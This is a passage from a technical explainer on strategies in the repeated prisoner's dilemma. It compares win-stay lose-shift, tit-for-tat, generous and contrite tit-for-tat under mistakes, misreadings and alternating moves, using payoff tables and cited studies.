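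WSLS has this weakness because it punishes for only one round. Grim trigger deters a deliberate defector at w ≥ 1/2 with the usual payoffs, but a pair that uses it hardly ever recovers from a mistake. Under an intermediate rule, both players would defect for two rounds after a mismatch and then return to cooperation. A defector would earn 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating, so the rule would deter defection for w above about 0.62. But players would need to remember more than the last round, because after DD they must know whether it was the first or second round of punishment.

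### Why tit-for-tat fails the same test

Two TFT players pass the test only by coincidence, because both indifference conditions that Kalai and colleagues found must hold at the same w. The first requires w = (T − R)/(R − S) and the second requires w = (P − S)/(T − P). These are equal only if T + S = R + P, which is true of every donation game but not of the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

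Even at the one discount factor that works, TFT players have only a weak reason to follow their rule. Kalai and colleagues note that any sequence of moves is then a best reply to TFT. Ann would do just as well by always defecting or tossing a coin as by copying Ben.

WSLS is an equilibrium over a range of discount factors, which matters because players rarely know exactly how likely another round is. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, address this by studying *Blackwell equilibria*, in which each player's strategy must be optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once. Two WSLS players meet this requirement whenever T + P < 2R, because their strategy stays optimal at every w above the threshold, but two TFT players never meet it.

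With mistakes, TFT is not even a good reply to itself on average. Suppose that Ben plays TFT and Ann always cooperates. When Ann defects by accident, she earns 5 and then 0 as Ben retaliates, one point less than she would earn from two rounds of mutual cooperation. When Ben defects by accident, she earns 0 instead of 3, but she keeps cooperating, so Ben does too. Her average is therefore 3 − 4ε, or 2.96 at an error rate of 0.01. If she plays TFT instead, she averages 2.25.

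Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out the best reply to each of the sixteen memory-one rules whose entries are all 0 or 1, in a donation game with very rare mistakes. The best reply to TFT is ALLC, and the best reply to ALLC is ALLD. Only three of the sixteen rules are ever best replies to themselves:

- ALLD always is.
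- Grim trigger is if b < 3c.
- WSLS is if b > 2c.

Of the three, only WSLS leads to cooperation.

Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium*, reports that the same three rules turn up when two players take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy. Ueda also proved that an equilibrium of this kind remains one when the players can learn strategies with longer memories. So a player who remembers the last ten rounds has no better reply to WSLS than WSLS itself, provided that WSLS was a best reply among the simple rules.

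### Evolutionary stability when players make mistakes

In an equilibrium, no player has a reason to leave a rule that everyone else follows. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, and this condition alone does not determine which one a population will end up in. Evolutionary stability is a stricter test. Roughly, a strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if a small group of players using another strategy cannot do better, on average, than the existing players.

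Without mistakes, the test is either too weak or too strict. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, gives an example with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Players who use a strategy he calls ALT alternate in step between cooperation and defection, and defect forever if anyone breaks the pattern. They earn 2 and 0 in turn, an average of 1, which is half of what they would earn by always cooperating. ALT still passes the weaker version of the test, because a newcomer who breaks the pattern gets 0 from then on, and a newcomer who follows it does no better than anyone else. If the test instead demands that newcomers do strictly worse, no pure strategy can pass, because a newcomer whose strategy differs only in situations that never arise does exactly as well as everyone else.

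Mistakes help because they make every situation arise sooner or later. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Robert Boyd proved that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players sometimes err and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. WSLS has this property when w is above its threshold, by the two-case check above. But Boyd showed that unconditional defection has it too, so his result allows cooperation to be stable but doesn't favour it over defection.

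Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, went further and found conditions under which only cooperation is stable. Bernergård (2010) describes their model in a summary with the same title. The game lasts forever, and the players care about their average payoff per round. They see each other's actual moves but not the intended ones. Their strategies must be finitely complex, which Bernergård takes to mean that a machine with a finite number of states could carry them out. Mistakes are so rare that players compare two strategies first by their payoffs with no mistakes, then, if those tie, by their payoffs after one mistake, then after two, and so on.

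Their first theorem for the prisoner's dilemma is that if a strategy is evolutionarily stable under these conditions, two players who use it earn R per round when neither makes a mistake. Any less cooperative strategy can be invaded, as ALT can. Suppose a mistake has broken the alternating pattern, so that ALT players will defect from now on. A newcomer behaves exactly like an ALT player until then and cooperates once to find out who the partner is. If the partner also cooperates, the newcomer keeps cooperating, and if not, the newcomer defects forever. Against an ALT player, the newcomer loses payoff in only one round, which doesn't change an average over infinitely many. Two newcomers go on to cooperate and get 2 per round, while two ALT players get 0. Newcomers therefore do at least as well as ALT players against everyone and better against each other, so they spread.

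The general proof applies the same idea to the history after which a strategy's players do worst. Such a history exists because the strategy is finitely complex. If the players' average payoff from then on is below what full cooperation would give, newcomers can use that moment to test their partners and spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a stable strategy must therefore lead its players back to full cooperation even from its worst history. TFT fails this requirement because, without further mistakes, two TFT players can be left in mutual defection for good. Grim trigger fails for the same reason. Two WSLS players return to full cooperation from any history within two rounds.

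They prove in their second theorem that stable cooperative strategies exist. Maskin's example is WSLS, which is evolutionarily stable for his payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which satisfy T + P < 2R. A stable cooperative strategy also exists for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but its players have to punish a deliberate defector with more than one round of mutual defection.

The argument against uncooperative strategies depends heavily on assuming that a one-round loss doesn't matter. It would matter to a player who expects ten more rounds, and to a few newcomers who rarely meet each other in a population where most players always defect. Maskin reports that he and Fudenberg later extended the theorems to small positive mistake rates and discount rates, so the assumption need not hold exactly. The theorems still concern very patient players, and they don't establish how long a population takes to reach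 a stable strategy.

### Could a newcomer learn the rule by watching?

In all of these arguments, players know their opponent's strategy. In reality, they would have to infer it from behaviour, and two WSLS players who rarely err look almost exactly like two unconditional cooperators. Kim and colleagues consider a newcomer, Alice, who watches many pairs and then picks the strategy she expects to earn the most. She watches long enough to see how people usually behave but not to learn how they respond to a mistake.

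The relevant concept is the *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which players respond optimally to beliefs that fit everything they have observed but may be wrong about situations they have never seen. A Nash equilibrium requires the beliefs to be correct.

If Alice sees almost nothing but cooperation, three of the sixteen rules fit: WSLS, ALLC and (1, 1, 1, 0), which defects only after mutual defection. Kim and colleagues suppose that she considers them equally likely. She then chooses WSLS if b > 4.5c. Otherwise she chooses (0, 0, 0, 1), which defects against cooperators, because two of the three rules would keep cooperating when she defects. If she knew that the others used WSLS, it would be her best reply whenever b > 2c. When b is between 2c and 4.5c, a WSLS population is in equilibrium if everyone knows the rule, but not if newcomers have to guess how others will react to a defection.

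If Alice sees almost nothing but defection, the rules that fit are ALLD, grim trigger and (0, 1, 1, 0), which cooperates only after a round in which the two players' moves differed. If she again considers these equally likely, she chooses WSLS when c/b is below 16/33 (about b > 2.06c). Kim and colleagues conclude that a population of defectors can become cooperative this way, because people who watch defectors cannot tell how those defectors would respond to cooperation. If b > 4.5c, the population then stays cooperative.

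This escape from defection depends on Alice believing that people who seem always to defect may be following an odd rule, (0, 1, 1, 0). It is the only one of the three rules to which WSLS is the best reply. A WSLS player exploits it: once she defects while her partner cooperates, both keep making the same moves, and she gets the highest payoff in nearly every round. By the inequalities that Kim and colleagues derive, if c/b is 0.2 and Alice has ruled out grim trigger, she chooses WSLS only if she gives the odd rule a probability above 23%. Otherwise she defects too.

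The protection of cooperation once it exists looks sturdier, since it asks Alice only to suspect that some cooperators would retaliate.

### Players with limited memory

*Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Romero, 2011) takes a different approach to WSLS by limiting what players can remember. At the start of the game, each player chooses a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the machine changes state depending on the partner's perceived move. Players carry out their own moves correctly but misread the partner's move with probability ε, and they care about their long-run average payoff.

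A two-state machine can play ALLC, ALLD, TFT, WSLS or steady alternation, among others. Romero looked for *robust* equilibria, ones that survive small changes to the payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma has only two kinds, one in which both players defect whatever they see and one in which both play WSLS. So WSLS is the only robust equilibrium in which players respond to each other. Romero's payoffs form a donation game with c = L and b = 1 + L, and the WSLS equilibrium exists when L < (1 − 2ε)³. At a 1% rate of misreading, this means b > 2.06c, close to the condition b > 2c without errors.

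Romero gives a simpler condition. When errors are rare enough, WSLS is an equilibrium if R > S and R > (T + P)/2, the second of which is the earlier condition T + P < 2R. The result also covers other games with two players and two moves, including some versions of stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of the one-round game, and chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.

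Romero gives a condition that equilibria between machines with any finite number of states must meet as errors become rare. Without errors, two machines eventually settle into a repeating pattern, and an error can move them to another. In equilibrium, every pattern in which the pair spends a lasting share of its time must give each player the best long-run payoff available against the other's machine. Two TFT players fail this condition because they spend half their time alternating and a quarter in mutual defection, while either could get nearly steady cooperation by switching to ALLC. Two WSLS players can settle only into mutual cooperation.

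Misreading causes a problem that Romero's assumptions hide. Suppose that Ann and Ben have been cooperating as WSLS players, and Ann registers a defection. If Ben never slips and follows the rule, she can be almost certain that she misread him and that he is about to cooperate. The rule tells her to defect, which would earn her T and then P. Ignoring what she saw would earn her R twice. WSLS is an equilibrium exactly when T + wP < R + wR, so whenever the rule deters deliberate defection, Ann does better by not punishing. But if she ignores apparent defections, Ben can defect without being punished.

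Romero's players never face this choice because they pick a simple machine once and keep it, but players who reconsider after every round do. For a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, Cavounidis and colleagues proved that when each player sees only a private signal, and the errors in the two signals are independent, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. More elaborate strategies can support cooperation in these games, but they rely on players being exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and a slight change in the discount factor removes that indifference. The problem does not arise in the rest of this section, where Ann and Ben both see the moves actually made and so always agree on whether their last moves were the same.

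## Does the recovery work with other partners and other kinds of error?

Two win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players recover from a mistake because both of them cooperate after mutual defection. A partner who uses a different rule may not cooperate at that point, or may go on cooperating while the WSLS player defects. Two WSLS players also recover when one of them misreads what happened, but they fail to recover if they take turns moving.

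### A partner who always defects

Suppose Ann plays WSLS and Ben always defects. Ann's payoffs are 0 and 1, and neither counts as a win, so she cooperates every second round and averages (S + P)/2 = 0.5. Ben alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as he would get from steady mutual cooperation.

A tit-for-tat (TFT) player in Ann's place loses only the first round. After that, both players defect and earn 1 point each per round. Over 200 rounds without errors, Ann earns 100 points with WSLS and would earn 199 with TFT.

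Ann keeps trying to cooperate because she remembers only the last round. She can't distinguish mutual defection with Ben from mutual defection with another WSLS player, who would cooperate next. Every second round she cooperates and earns P − S = 1 point less than if she had defected.

Grim trigger players are nearly as bad for Ann. After the first mistake, they behave like Ben until they cooperate by accident in a round when she cooperates too. At an error rate of 0.01, that takes about 200 rounds.

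### A partner who always cooperates

If Ben always cooperates, he and Ann cooperate until one of them makes a mistake. If Ann defects by accident, she gets 5, counts it as a win and keeps defecting. If Ben defects by accident, Ann gets 0 and switches to defection. He cooperates again in the next round, so she gets 5 and keeps defecting.

The exploitation lasts until the next mistake. If Ann cooperates by accident, she gets 3 and keeps cooperating. If Ben defects by accident, both get 1 and Ann switches to cooperation. Mistakes are as likely to start the exploitation as to stop it, so over a long game Ann defects half the time. She averages (R + T)/2 = 4, and Ben averages (R + S)/2 = 1.5.

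WSLS gains from meeting an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) only if the game is long compared with the time between mistakes. Hauert and Stenull (2002), in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma*, computed payoffs for T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 at an error rate of 0.01. In games of 10 rounds on average, WSLS earned 3.10 per round against ALLC, barely more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. In games of 1,000 rounds it earned 3.46, close to the limit of 3.5. Against an unconditional defector (ALLD), WSLS does badly from the start, earning 0.50 in the short games and 0.53 in the long ones.

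### A partner who plays tit-for-tat

Ann still plays WSLS, Ben now plays TFT, and Ann defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | Ann (WSLS) | Ben (TFT) | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | C | C | 3 | 3 | |
| 3 | D | C | 5 | 0 | Ann's mistake |
| 4 | D | D | 1 | 1 | Ann stays, Ben copies |
| 5 | C | D | 0 | 5 | Ann shifts, Ben copies |
| 6 | D | C | 5 | 0 | Ann shifts, Ben copies |
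| 7 | D | D | 1 | 1 | Ann stays, Ben copies |

Rounds 4 to 6 then repeat. The outcomes cycle through DD, CD and DC, with Ann's move written first, and each player averages a payoff of 2 per round.

After the mutual defection in round 4, Ann cooperates in round 5, as she would with a WSLS partner. But Ben copies her defection from round 4, so she gets 0. She goes back to defecting in round 6, while Ben copies her cooperation from round 5. If she had cooperated in both rounds, they would have returned to mutual cooperation in round 6. Cooperating once after mutual defection ends the defection for good only if the partner cooperates in the same round.

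The pair needs another mistake to leave the cycle, and most mistakes only move them to a different point in it. They return to CC only if Ann cooperates by accident in the round after CD, or Ben does in the round after DD. At an error rate of 0.01, they cooperate for about 50 rounds at a time and then spend about 150 in the cycle. Each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of the rounds, and both players average (T + R + P + S)/4 = 2.25, the same as two TFT players.

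The formulas of Imhof and colleagues give the long-run payoffs for every pairing of the four rules. The table shows the average payoff per round to the player in the left column, for T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and an error rate just above zero.

| | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Against WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **ALLD** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **TFT** | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
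| **WSLS** | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

At an error rate of 0.01, no entry changes by more than 0.07. If the error rate were zero, however, WSLS would cooperate forever with ALLC and TFT, and both players would earn 3.

WSLS does at least as well as TFT against every partner in the table except ALLD, so how the two compare overall depends largely on how many players always defect. In an evolving population, that number can change. The ability of WSLS to exploit ALLC also matters there, because it stops unconditional cooperators from replacing WSLS players.

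### Taking turns

So far both players have moved at the same time. In many exchanges, though, one person helps now and the other returns the favour later. Neill's *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma* gives the example of presents, which people exchange simultaneously at Christmas and in turn on birthdays. Vampire bats that share food with hungry companions also take turns, because only a bat with food to spare can choose whether to share.

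It is not always obvious whether an interaction is simultaneous or alternating. Neill's clearest example of simultaneous play is a pair of stickleback fish approaching a predator together, but *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) lists the same behaviour among the cases better modelled as taking turns.

Theorists call the version in which players take turns the *alternating* prisoner's dilemma. Each move has its own payoff, as in the donation game. On her turn, Ann looks at her own last move and Ben's move since then. If she plays WSLS, she cooperates when the two moves match and defects when they differ.

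Suppose both play WSLS and Ann defects by accident on move 3.

| Move | Player | Own last move | Partner's move since | New move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ann | C | C | D (mistake) |
| 4 | Ben | C | D | D |
| 5 | Ann | D | D | C |
| 6 | Ben | D | C | D |
| 7 | Ann | C | D | D |
| 8 | Ben | D | D | C |
| 9 | Ann | D | C | D |

The sequence D, D, C repeats until someone makes another mistake. Up to move 5, play goes as in the simultaneous game. Ann defects, Ben retaliates, and Ann responds to mutual defection by cooperating. In the simultaneous game Ben would cooperate in the same round, but here he moves after her and sees that she cooperated after he defected. That is a win for him, so he defects again, and Ann defects in response on move 7.

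In the simultaneous game, both players check whether the moves in the last round matched, so they always reach the same answer. In the alternating game, they compare different pairs of moves. Ann compares her move with Ben's reply, and Ben compares his reply with her next move. After a mistake their answers differ, and they never switch to cooperation together.

If we group the moves into rounds with Ann moving first, the outcomes cycle through DC, DD and CD, as they do when a WSLS player meets a TFT player and both move simultaneously. Each of the four outcomes also has the same long-run share, a quarter, so two WSLS players average (b − c)/2 at any positive error rate.

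Two TFT players also average (b − c)/2 in the alternating game. Each move copies the one before it, so one mistake takes them straight into mutual defection and another takes them back out, and they never alternate between CD and DC. At an error rate of 0.01, they take about 50 rounds on average to return from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, compared with 200 in the simultaneous game. Sigmund and Nowak (1994) note in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma* that the overall payoff is the same in both versions whenever players react only to the partner's last move.

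A WSLS player and a TFT player do recover when they take turns. Suppose Ann, who plays WSLS, defects by accident, and Ben, who plays TFT, copies her. Ann sees that both defected, so she switches to cooperation, and Ben copies that too. Because he returns her cooperation before she moves again, she keeps cooperating. Taking turns therefore reverses the result for simultaneous moves, where WSLS players recover with each other but not with TFT players.

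Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) calculated payoffs for the alternating game in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. The figures below are total payoffs over 100 rounds with b = 3, c = 1 and an error rate of 5%. Two players who always cooperated without error would earn 200 each.

| Pair | Payoff to the first | Payoff to the second |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC and ALLC | 190.0 | 190.0 |
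| TFT and WSLS | 176.7 | 162.3 |
| Forgiver and Forgiver | 174.8 | 174.8 |
| WSLS and WSLS | 106.5 | 106.5 |
| TFT and TFT | 104.5 | 104.5 |

*Forgiver*, also called Firm-but-Fair, is the rule (1, 0, 1, 1). Its players retaliate once against a defection, then go back to cooperating whatever the partner does next. It differs from WSLS only after DC, when the player has defected and the partner has cooperated. If Ann and Ben both use it, Ben cooperates on move 6 instead of defecting, and they are cooperating again. In the simultaneous game, a pair using Forgiver alternates between CD and DC after one mistake. Forgiver therefore corrects mistakes when players take turns but not when they move simultaneously, and the reverse is true of WSLS.

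### Which rules hold up when players take turns

Park and colleagues worked out which memory-one rules can keep two players cooperating in an equilibrium of the alternating game. They first proved that a player facing a memory-one partner loses nothing by ignoring their own past moves. When Ann is about to move, Ben's next decision will depend on his last move and the move she is about to make, so her earlier moves no longer affect him. To test whether a rule is a best reply to itself, they therefore only had to compare it with four others: ALLC, ALLD, TFT and the rule that does the opposite of TFT.

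If players never make mistakes, the same memory-one rules sustain cooperation in the simultaneous and alternating games, and WSLS is one of them when b is at least 2c. With mistakes, the condition for sustaining cooperation in the alternating game is much stricter. Players must always cooperate if the partner has just cooperated, whatever they did themselves. WSLS fails this condition because its players keep defecting after they defect against a cooperator.

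After mutual defection, players must cooperate with one particular probability q. Suppose Ben has just defected and Ann is deciding what to do. If she cooperates, she pays c, and he is then certain to cooperate. If she defects and he uses a rule like Forgiver but with q as its last number, he cooperates with probability q anyway. Her cooperation therefore raises her expected benefit by (1 − q)b. If that were more than c, she would do better to forgive every defection, as ALLC does. If it were less, she would do better never to forgive, as TFT does. Neither is an improvement only if (1 − q)b = c, so q = 1 − c/b. With b = 3c, this is two thirds. (The formula that Park and colleagues give for a positive error rate is slightly different, and gives 0.66 at an error rate of 0.01.)

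Forgiver, with q = 1, is therefore not an equilibrium, and neither is any other cooperative rule whose four probabilities are all 0 or 1. Even the rules that randomise correctly are not evolutionarily stable, because players who use ALLC or TFT can enter the population without doing any worse. WSLS in the simultaneous game is simpler and more secure than these rules.

This affects how much players cooperate less than one might expect. In simulations by Park and colleagues, cooperation was about equally common whether players took turns or moved at the same time, as long as they made no mistakes. At an error rate of 0.02, it was less common when they took turns, mainly at intermediate values of b/c. The players who cooperated used rules close to the predicted ones, and when b was 3c they cooperated about two thirds of the time after mutual defection. When chance decided who moved next, so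 that one player could move several times in a row, cooperation became even less likely, but the rules that supported it hardly changed.

WSLS did poorly when Zagorsky and colleagues followed populations that started with random mixtures of 26 simple strategies, again with b = 3 and c = 1. In 77% of cases, the population settled into a cooperative mixture in which 82.6% of players used Forgiver and 0.4% used WSLS. The few WSLS players survived by exploiting unconditional cooperators.

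Remembering more moves might help. Sigmund and Nowak found that WSLS strategies succeed in the alternating game only if players have a longer memory of past encounters. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, conjecture that the simultaneous and alternating games become more alike as memory grows, because the partner's latest move becomes a smaller part of what each player knows. Two rounds of memory are not enough to remove the difference, however. Park and colleagues checked the deterministic rules that use two rounds and found many stable ones in the simultaneous game, several of them highly cooperative. In the alternating game, only ALLD was stable over a wide range of conditions.

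### Misreading a move

The mistakes so far have all been slips in carrying out a move. Players can also misread the partner's move or misremember their own. Suppose Ann and Ben both play WSLS, move simultaneously and have been cooperating. The table shows what follows from one error in round 3, with Ann's move listed first.

| Error in round 3 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
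| Ann defects by accident | DC | DD | CC | CC |
| Ben thinks Ann defected | CC | CD | DD | CC |
| Ben thinks he himself defected | CC | CD | DD | CC |
| Ann defects by accident and doesn't notice | DC | CD | DD | CC |

In the second row, Ben believes he got 0 and switches to defection. In the third, he believes he defected and got 5, so he defects again. Either way, he defects in round 4 while Ann cooperates. Both see this correctly, both defect in round 5, and both return to cooperation in round 6. A misreading therefore has the same effect as a slip made one round later, and the pair loses the same number of points.

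In the last row, Ann thinks both cooperated, so she cooperates again while Ben retaliates. This adds one round to the recovery. Each player earns 6 points over rounds 3 to 5, instead of 9.

Ann and Ben recover in every case because they look back only one round. Their different beliefs about round 3 affect their moves in round 4, but neither player uses them after that. Rules that keep a longer record can be more fragile. For example, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) point out in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* that contrite tit-for-tat copes with slips but not with misreadings.

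Misreadings make errors more frequent. Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, gives WSLS players separate probabilities of slipping, misreading the partner's move and misreading their own move. Any one of these errors reverses the player's next move, and any two cancel out. If each has a probability of 1%, the player makes the wrong move about 2.9% of the time. The exact formula for two WSLS players then gives an average payoff of 2.86, down from 2.95 with slips alone. Two TFT players still average 2.25.

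Ioannou compared win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) with always cooperating (ALLC) and always defecting (ALLD) at the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, giving all three kinds of error the same probability. Against each of the three rules, ALLD did best when errors were rare, WSLS did best at intermediate error rates, and ALLC did best at high error rates, where a player who intends to cooperate mostly defects.

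The result for rare errors depends heavily on the payoffs. With these payoffs, ALLD has a slight edge over WSLS when slips are the only errors. Misreadings widen that edge, because ALLD players defect whatever they see. At a 1% rate for each kind of error, ALLD averages 2.985 against WSLS, while WSLS averages 2.86 against itself. If T were 4 instead of 5, ALLD would average about 2.5 and WSLS about 2.8.

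An earlier study, Ioannou's *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (2013), let simple machines evolve while they played the same game with slips and misreadings. Misreadings lowered the machines' scores more than slips did. Once errors were common enough, the population converged on ALLD. Slips may have done less damage because some of them help. When two players always defect, an accidental cooperation raises the partner's payoff from 1 to 5 and lowers the player's own only from 1 to 0. At a slip rate of 10%, two ALLD players average 1.29 instead of 1. Misreadings don't raise their scores, because ALLD players defect whatever they think they saw.

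## Can tit-for-tat be repaired?

Several changes to tit-for-tat (TFT) let two players return to cooperation within a few rounds of a mistake: players can forgive some defections, accept punishment for their own, or remember more than one round. These repairs differ in how fast two players using the same strategy recover and in how much each loses to a player who always defects (ALLD). At an error rate of 0.01, two TFT players take 200 rounds on average to get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, while two win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players take one. Against ALLD, a TFT player loses only the first round, but a WSLS player loses half a point per round.

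### Forgiving some defections

A generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) player always returns cooperation, and answers a defection with cooperation with a fixed probability q. Molander showed in 1985 that some unconditional generosity remedies TFT's trouble with mistakes without exposing players to exploitation. This holds only up to a certain value of q, because a partner who is forgiven too often gains by defecting.

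To find that value, suppose Ben plays GTFT in a very long game without errors. Ann averages R if she always cooperates. Ben responds only to her last move, so she has just two other patterns to consider:

- If she always defects, Ben cooperates with probability q in each round, and she averages qT + (1 − q)P. This is no more than R if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).
- If she alternates, she gets T whenever she defects, because Ben is answering a cooperation. When she cooperates he is answering a defection, so she gets R with probability q and S otherwise. Her average is no more than R if q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

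The most generous safe value is the smaller of the two limits:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so q = 1/3. In the donation game, both limits equal 1 − c/b.

Now suppose Ann and Ben both play GTFT with q = 1/3 and have just defected. In the next round both cooperate with probability 1/9, both defect again with probability 4/9, and only one cooperates with probability 4/9. If only Ann cooperates, Ben is certain to return her cooperation, and she forgives his defection with probability 1/3. If she doesn't, they swap roles and try again, so they need three rounds on average. The expected number of rounds N from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is therefore

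N = 1 + (4/9) × 3 + (4/9)N, so N = 4.2.

An error rate of 0.01 hardly changes this. At that rate, two GTFT players average 2.97 per round, slightly more than the 2.95 of two WSLS players. The GTFT players take longer to recover from a mistake, but in most of those rounds one of them cooperates, which gives the pair a higher total payoff than mutual defection would.

Two players can escape mutual defection even if only one of them is generous. If Ann plays generous tit-for-tat and Ben plays ordinary tit-for-tat, they reach mutual cooperation in eight rounds on average. A win-stay, lose-shift player and a tit-for-tat player get stuck in a cycle instead.

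Against a partner who always defects, Ann cooperates in a third of the rounds and averages 0.67. The partner averages 2.33, less than the 3 they would have earned by cooperating. Molander's claim about exploitation is true only in the sense that a partner has no reason to always defect against a GTFT player. The GTFT player still scores less than a partner who does.

Players who look only at the partner's last move have to randomise if they want to forgive some defections and not others. Yi and colleagues see this as a drawback for public policy, where random decisions are unpopular.

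### How stable is generosity?

Sigmund (2010) shows in *The Calculus of Selfishness* that Ann's best response changes at the safe value of q, 1 − c/b. In the donation game, suppose again that Ben plays GTFT. As in the alternating game, each additional cooperation by Ann lowers her payoff by c and raises it by b(1 − q) on average. She therefore gains by cooperating more when q is below 1 − c/b, even to the point of overlooking every defection, and by cooperating less when q is above it. At exactly 1 − c/b, she earns b − c whatever she does.

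Two GTFT players at that value are therefore in equilibrium, but neither has a positive reason to keep cooperating. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, give conditions for every equilibrium in which both players use the same reactive strategy, assuming no errors and no discounting. If p is the probability of cooperating after a cooperation, their conditions give the following equilibria in the donation game:

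| Probabilities | What two such players do |
|---|---|
| p = 1, q ≤ 1 − c/b | Always cooperate |
| q = 0, p ≤ c/b | Always defect |
| p − q = c/b, with p < 1 and q > 0 | Mix both moves, and give any partner the same payoff |

TFT and GTFT are at opposite ends of the top row. TFT qualifies only if both players open with cooperation, because they would never return to mutual cooperation after an opening defection.

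Lesigang and colleagues also simulated a population of 100 players who could cooperate fully, defect, or choose a lesser form of cooperation that sacrificed less and helped the partner less. Among equilibrium strategies, new strategies most often displaced those that give every partner the same payoff. As the benefit of full cooperation rose, strategies whose players always cooperate with each other became the most common.

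Players may also be able to learn the right amount of generosity. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 learners in a donation game with b = 2c. Each started with random values of p and q, played everyone in every step, and then shifted both values in whichever direction would raise its payoff fastest. The learners ended up always defecting when they all adjusted at the same speed, but when their speeds differed, they approached GTFT, with q close to 1 − c/b = 1/2.

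In both populations q first fell almost to zero. Where learning speeds varied, some slow learners still had a high p at that point, so cooperating with them earned a higher payoff, and the others raised their own p. Once most learners were returning cooperation, forgiving also earned a higher payoff, and q rose. When the average q neared 1/2, a few learners began defecting more, and most of the others responded by forgiving less.

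When all the learners adjusted at the same speed, a small increase in everyone's q was enough to end cooperation permanently. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations at random 500 times under each condition. Populations with varied learning speeds always returned to a p near 1, while those with a single speed never did. Small random changes to the strategies also led single-speed populations to something like GTFT, but they didn't have this effect on an isolated pair. The learners could use only reactive strategies, so the simulations don't show whether they would have adopted WSLS instead.

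### Softening win-stay, lose-shift

WSLS players lose to defectors because they always cooperate after mutual defection. They could instead cooperate at that point with some probability x, which makes the strategy (1, 0, 0, x). Two such players return to cooperation only if both cooperate in the same round. If only one does, both defect in the next round and have to start again. Without errors,

N = 1 + 2x(1 − x)(1 + N) + (1 − x)²N,

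which gives N = (1 + 2x(1 − x))/x².

Against ALLD, a player using this rule averages 1/(1 + x). The table compares the rule with GTFT, with q set so that a player using either one loses the same amount to a defector.

| x | Average against ALLD | Rounds from DD to CC, softened WSLS | Rounds from DD to CC, GTFT with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
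| 0.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 118 | 16.2 |

Caution slows GTFT players much less than softened WSLS players. One GTFT player can cooperate first and the other will return it, while softened WSLS players both have to cooperate in the same round by chance. If x is 0.1, that happens in one of every hundred rounds of mutual defection. At an error rate of 0.01, mistakes shorten the wait from 118 rounds to about 102. The GTFT players in the top two rows recover quickly, but their q is above 1/3, so a partner could exploit them by alternating.

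With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ordinary WSLS doesn't quite deter defection, but a little hesitation to cooperate after mutual defection helps. If WSLS players cooperate after mutual defection with probability x = 0.9 and the error rate is 0.01, a player who always defects against them averages 2.88 per round, while one who uses the same rule averages 2.94.

### Accepting punishment

GTFT players forgive without knowing who was at fault, whereas contrite tit-for-tat players keep track of fault using a rule that Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. Each player has a *standing*, which is good or bad and starts out good. As Boerlijst and colleagues define it, players who cooperate are in good standing, and players who defect are in bad standing unless they were in good standing and their partner was in bad standing. A contrite player defects only when in good standing with a partner in bad standing.

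Suppose Ann and Ben both follow this rule, and Ann defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's standing afterwards | Ben's standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | C | C | Good | Good |
| 3 | D (mistake) | C | Bad | Good |
| 4 | C | D | Good | Good |
| 5 | C | C | Good | Good |

Ben's defection in round 4 is justified, so Ann doesn't retaliate. Over rounds 3 and 4, each player gets 5 once and 0 once, for a total one point below what mutual cooperation would have given them. Further mistakes can lead to mutual defection. The players then return to mutual cooperation in one round if both are in bad standing, and in two rounds if only one is.

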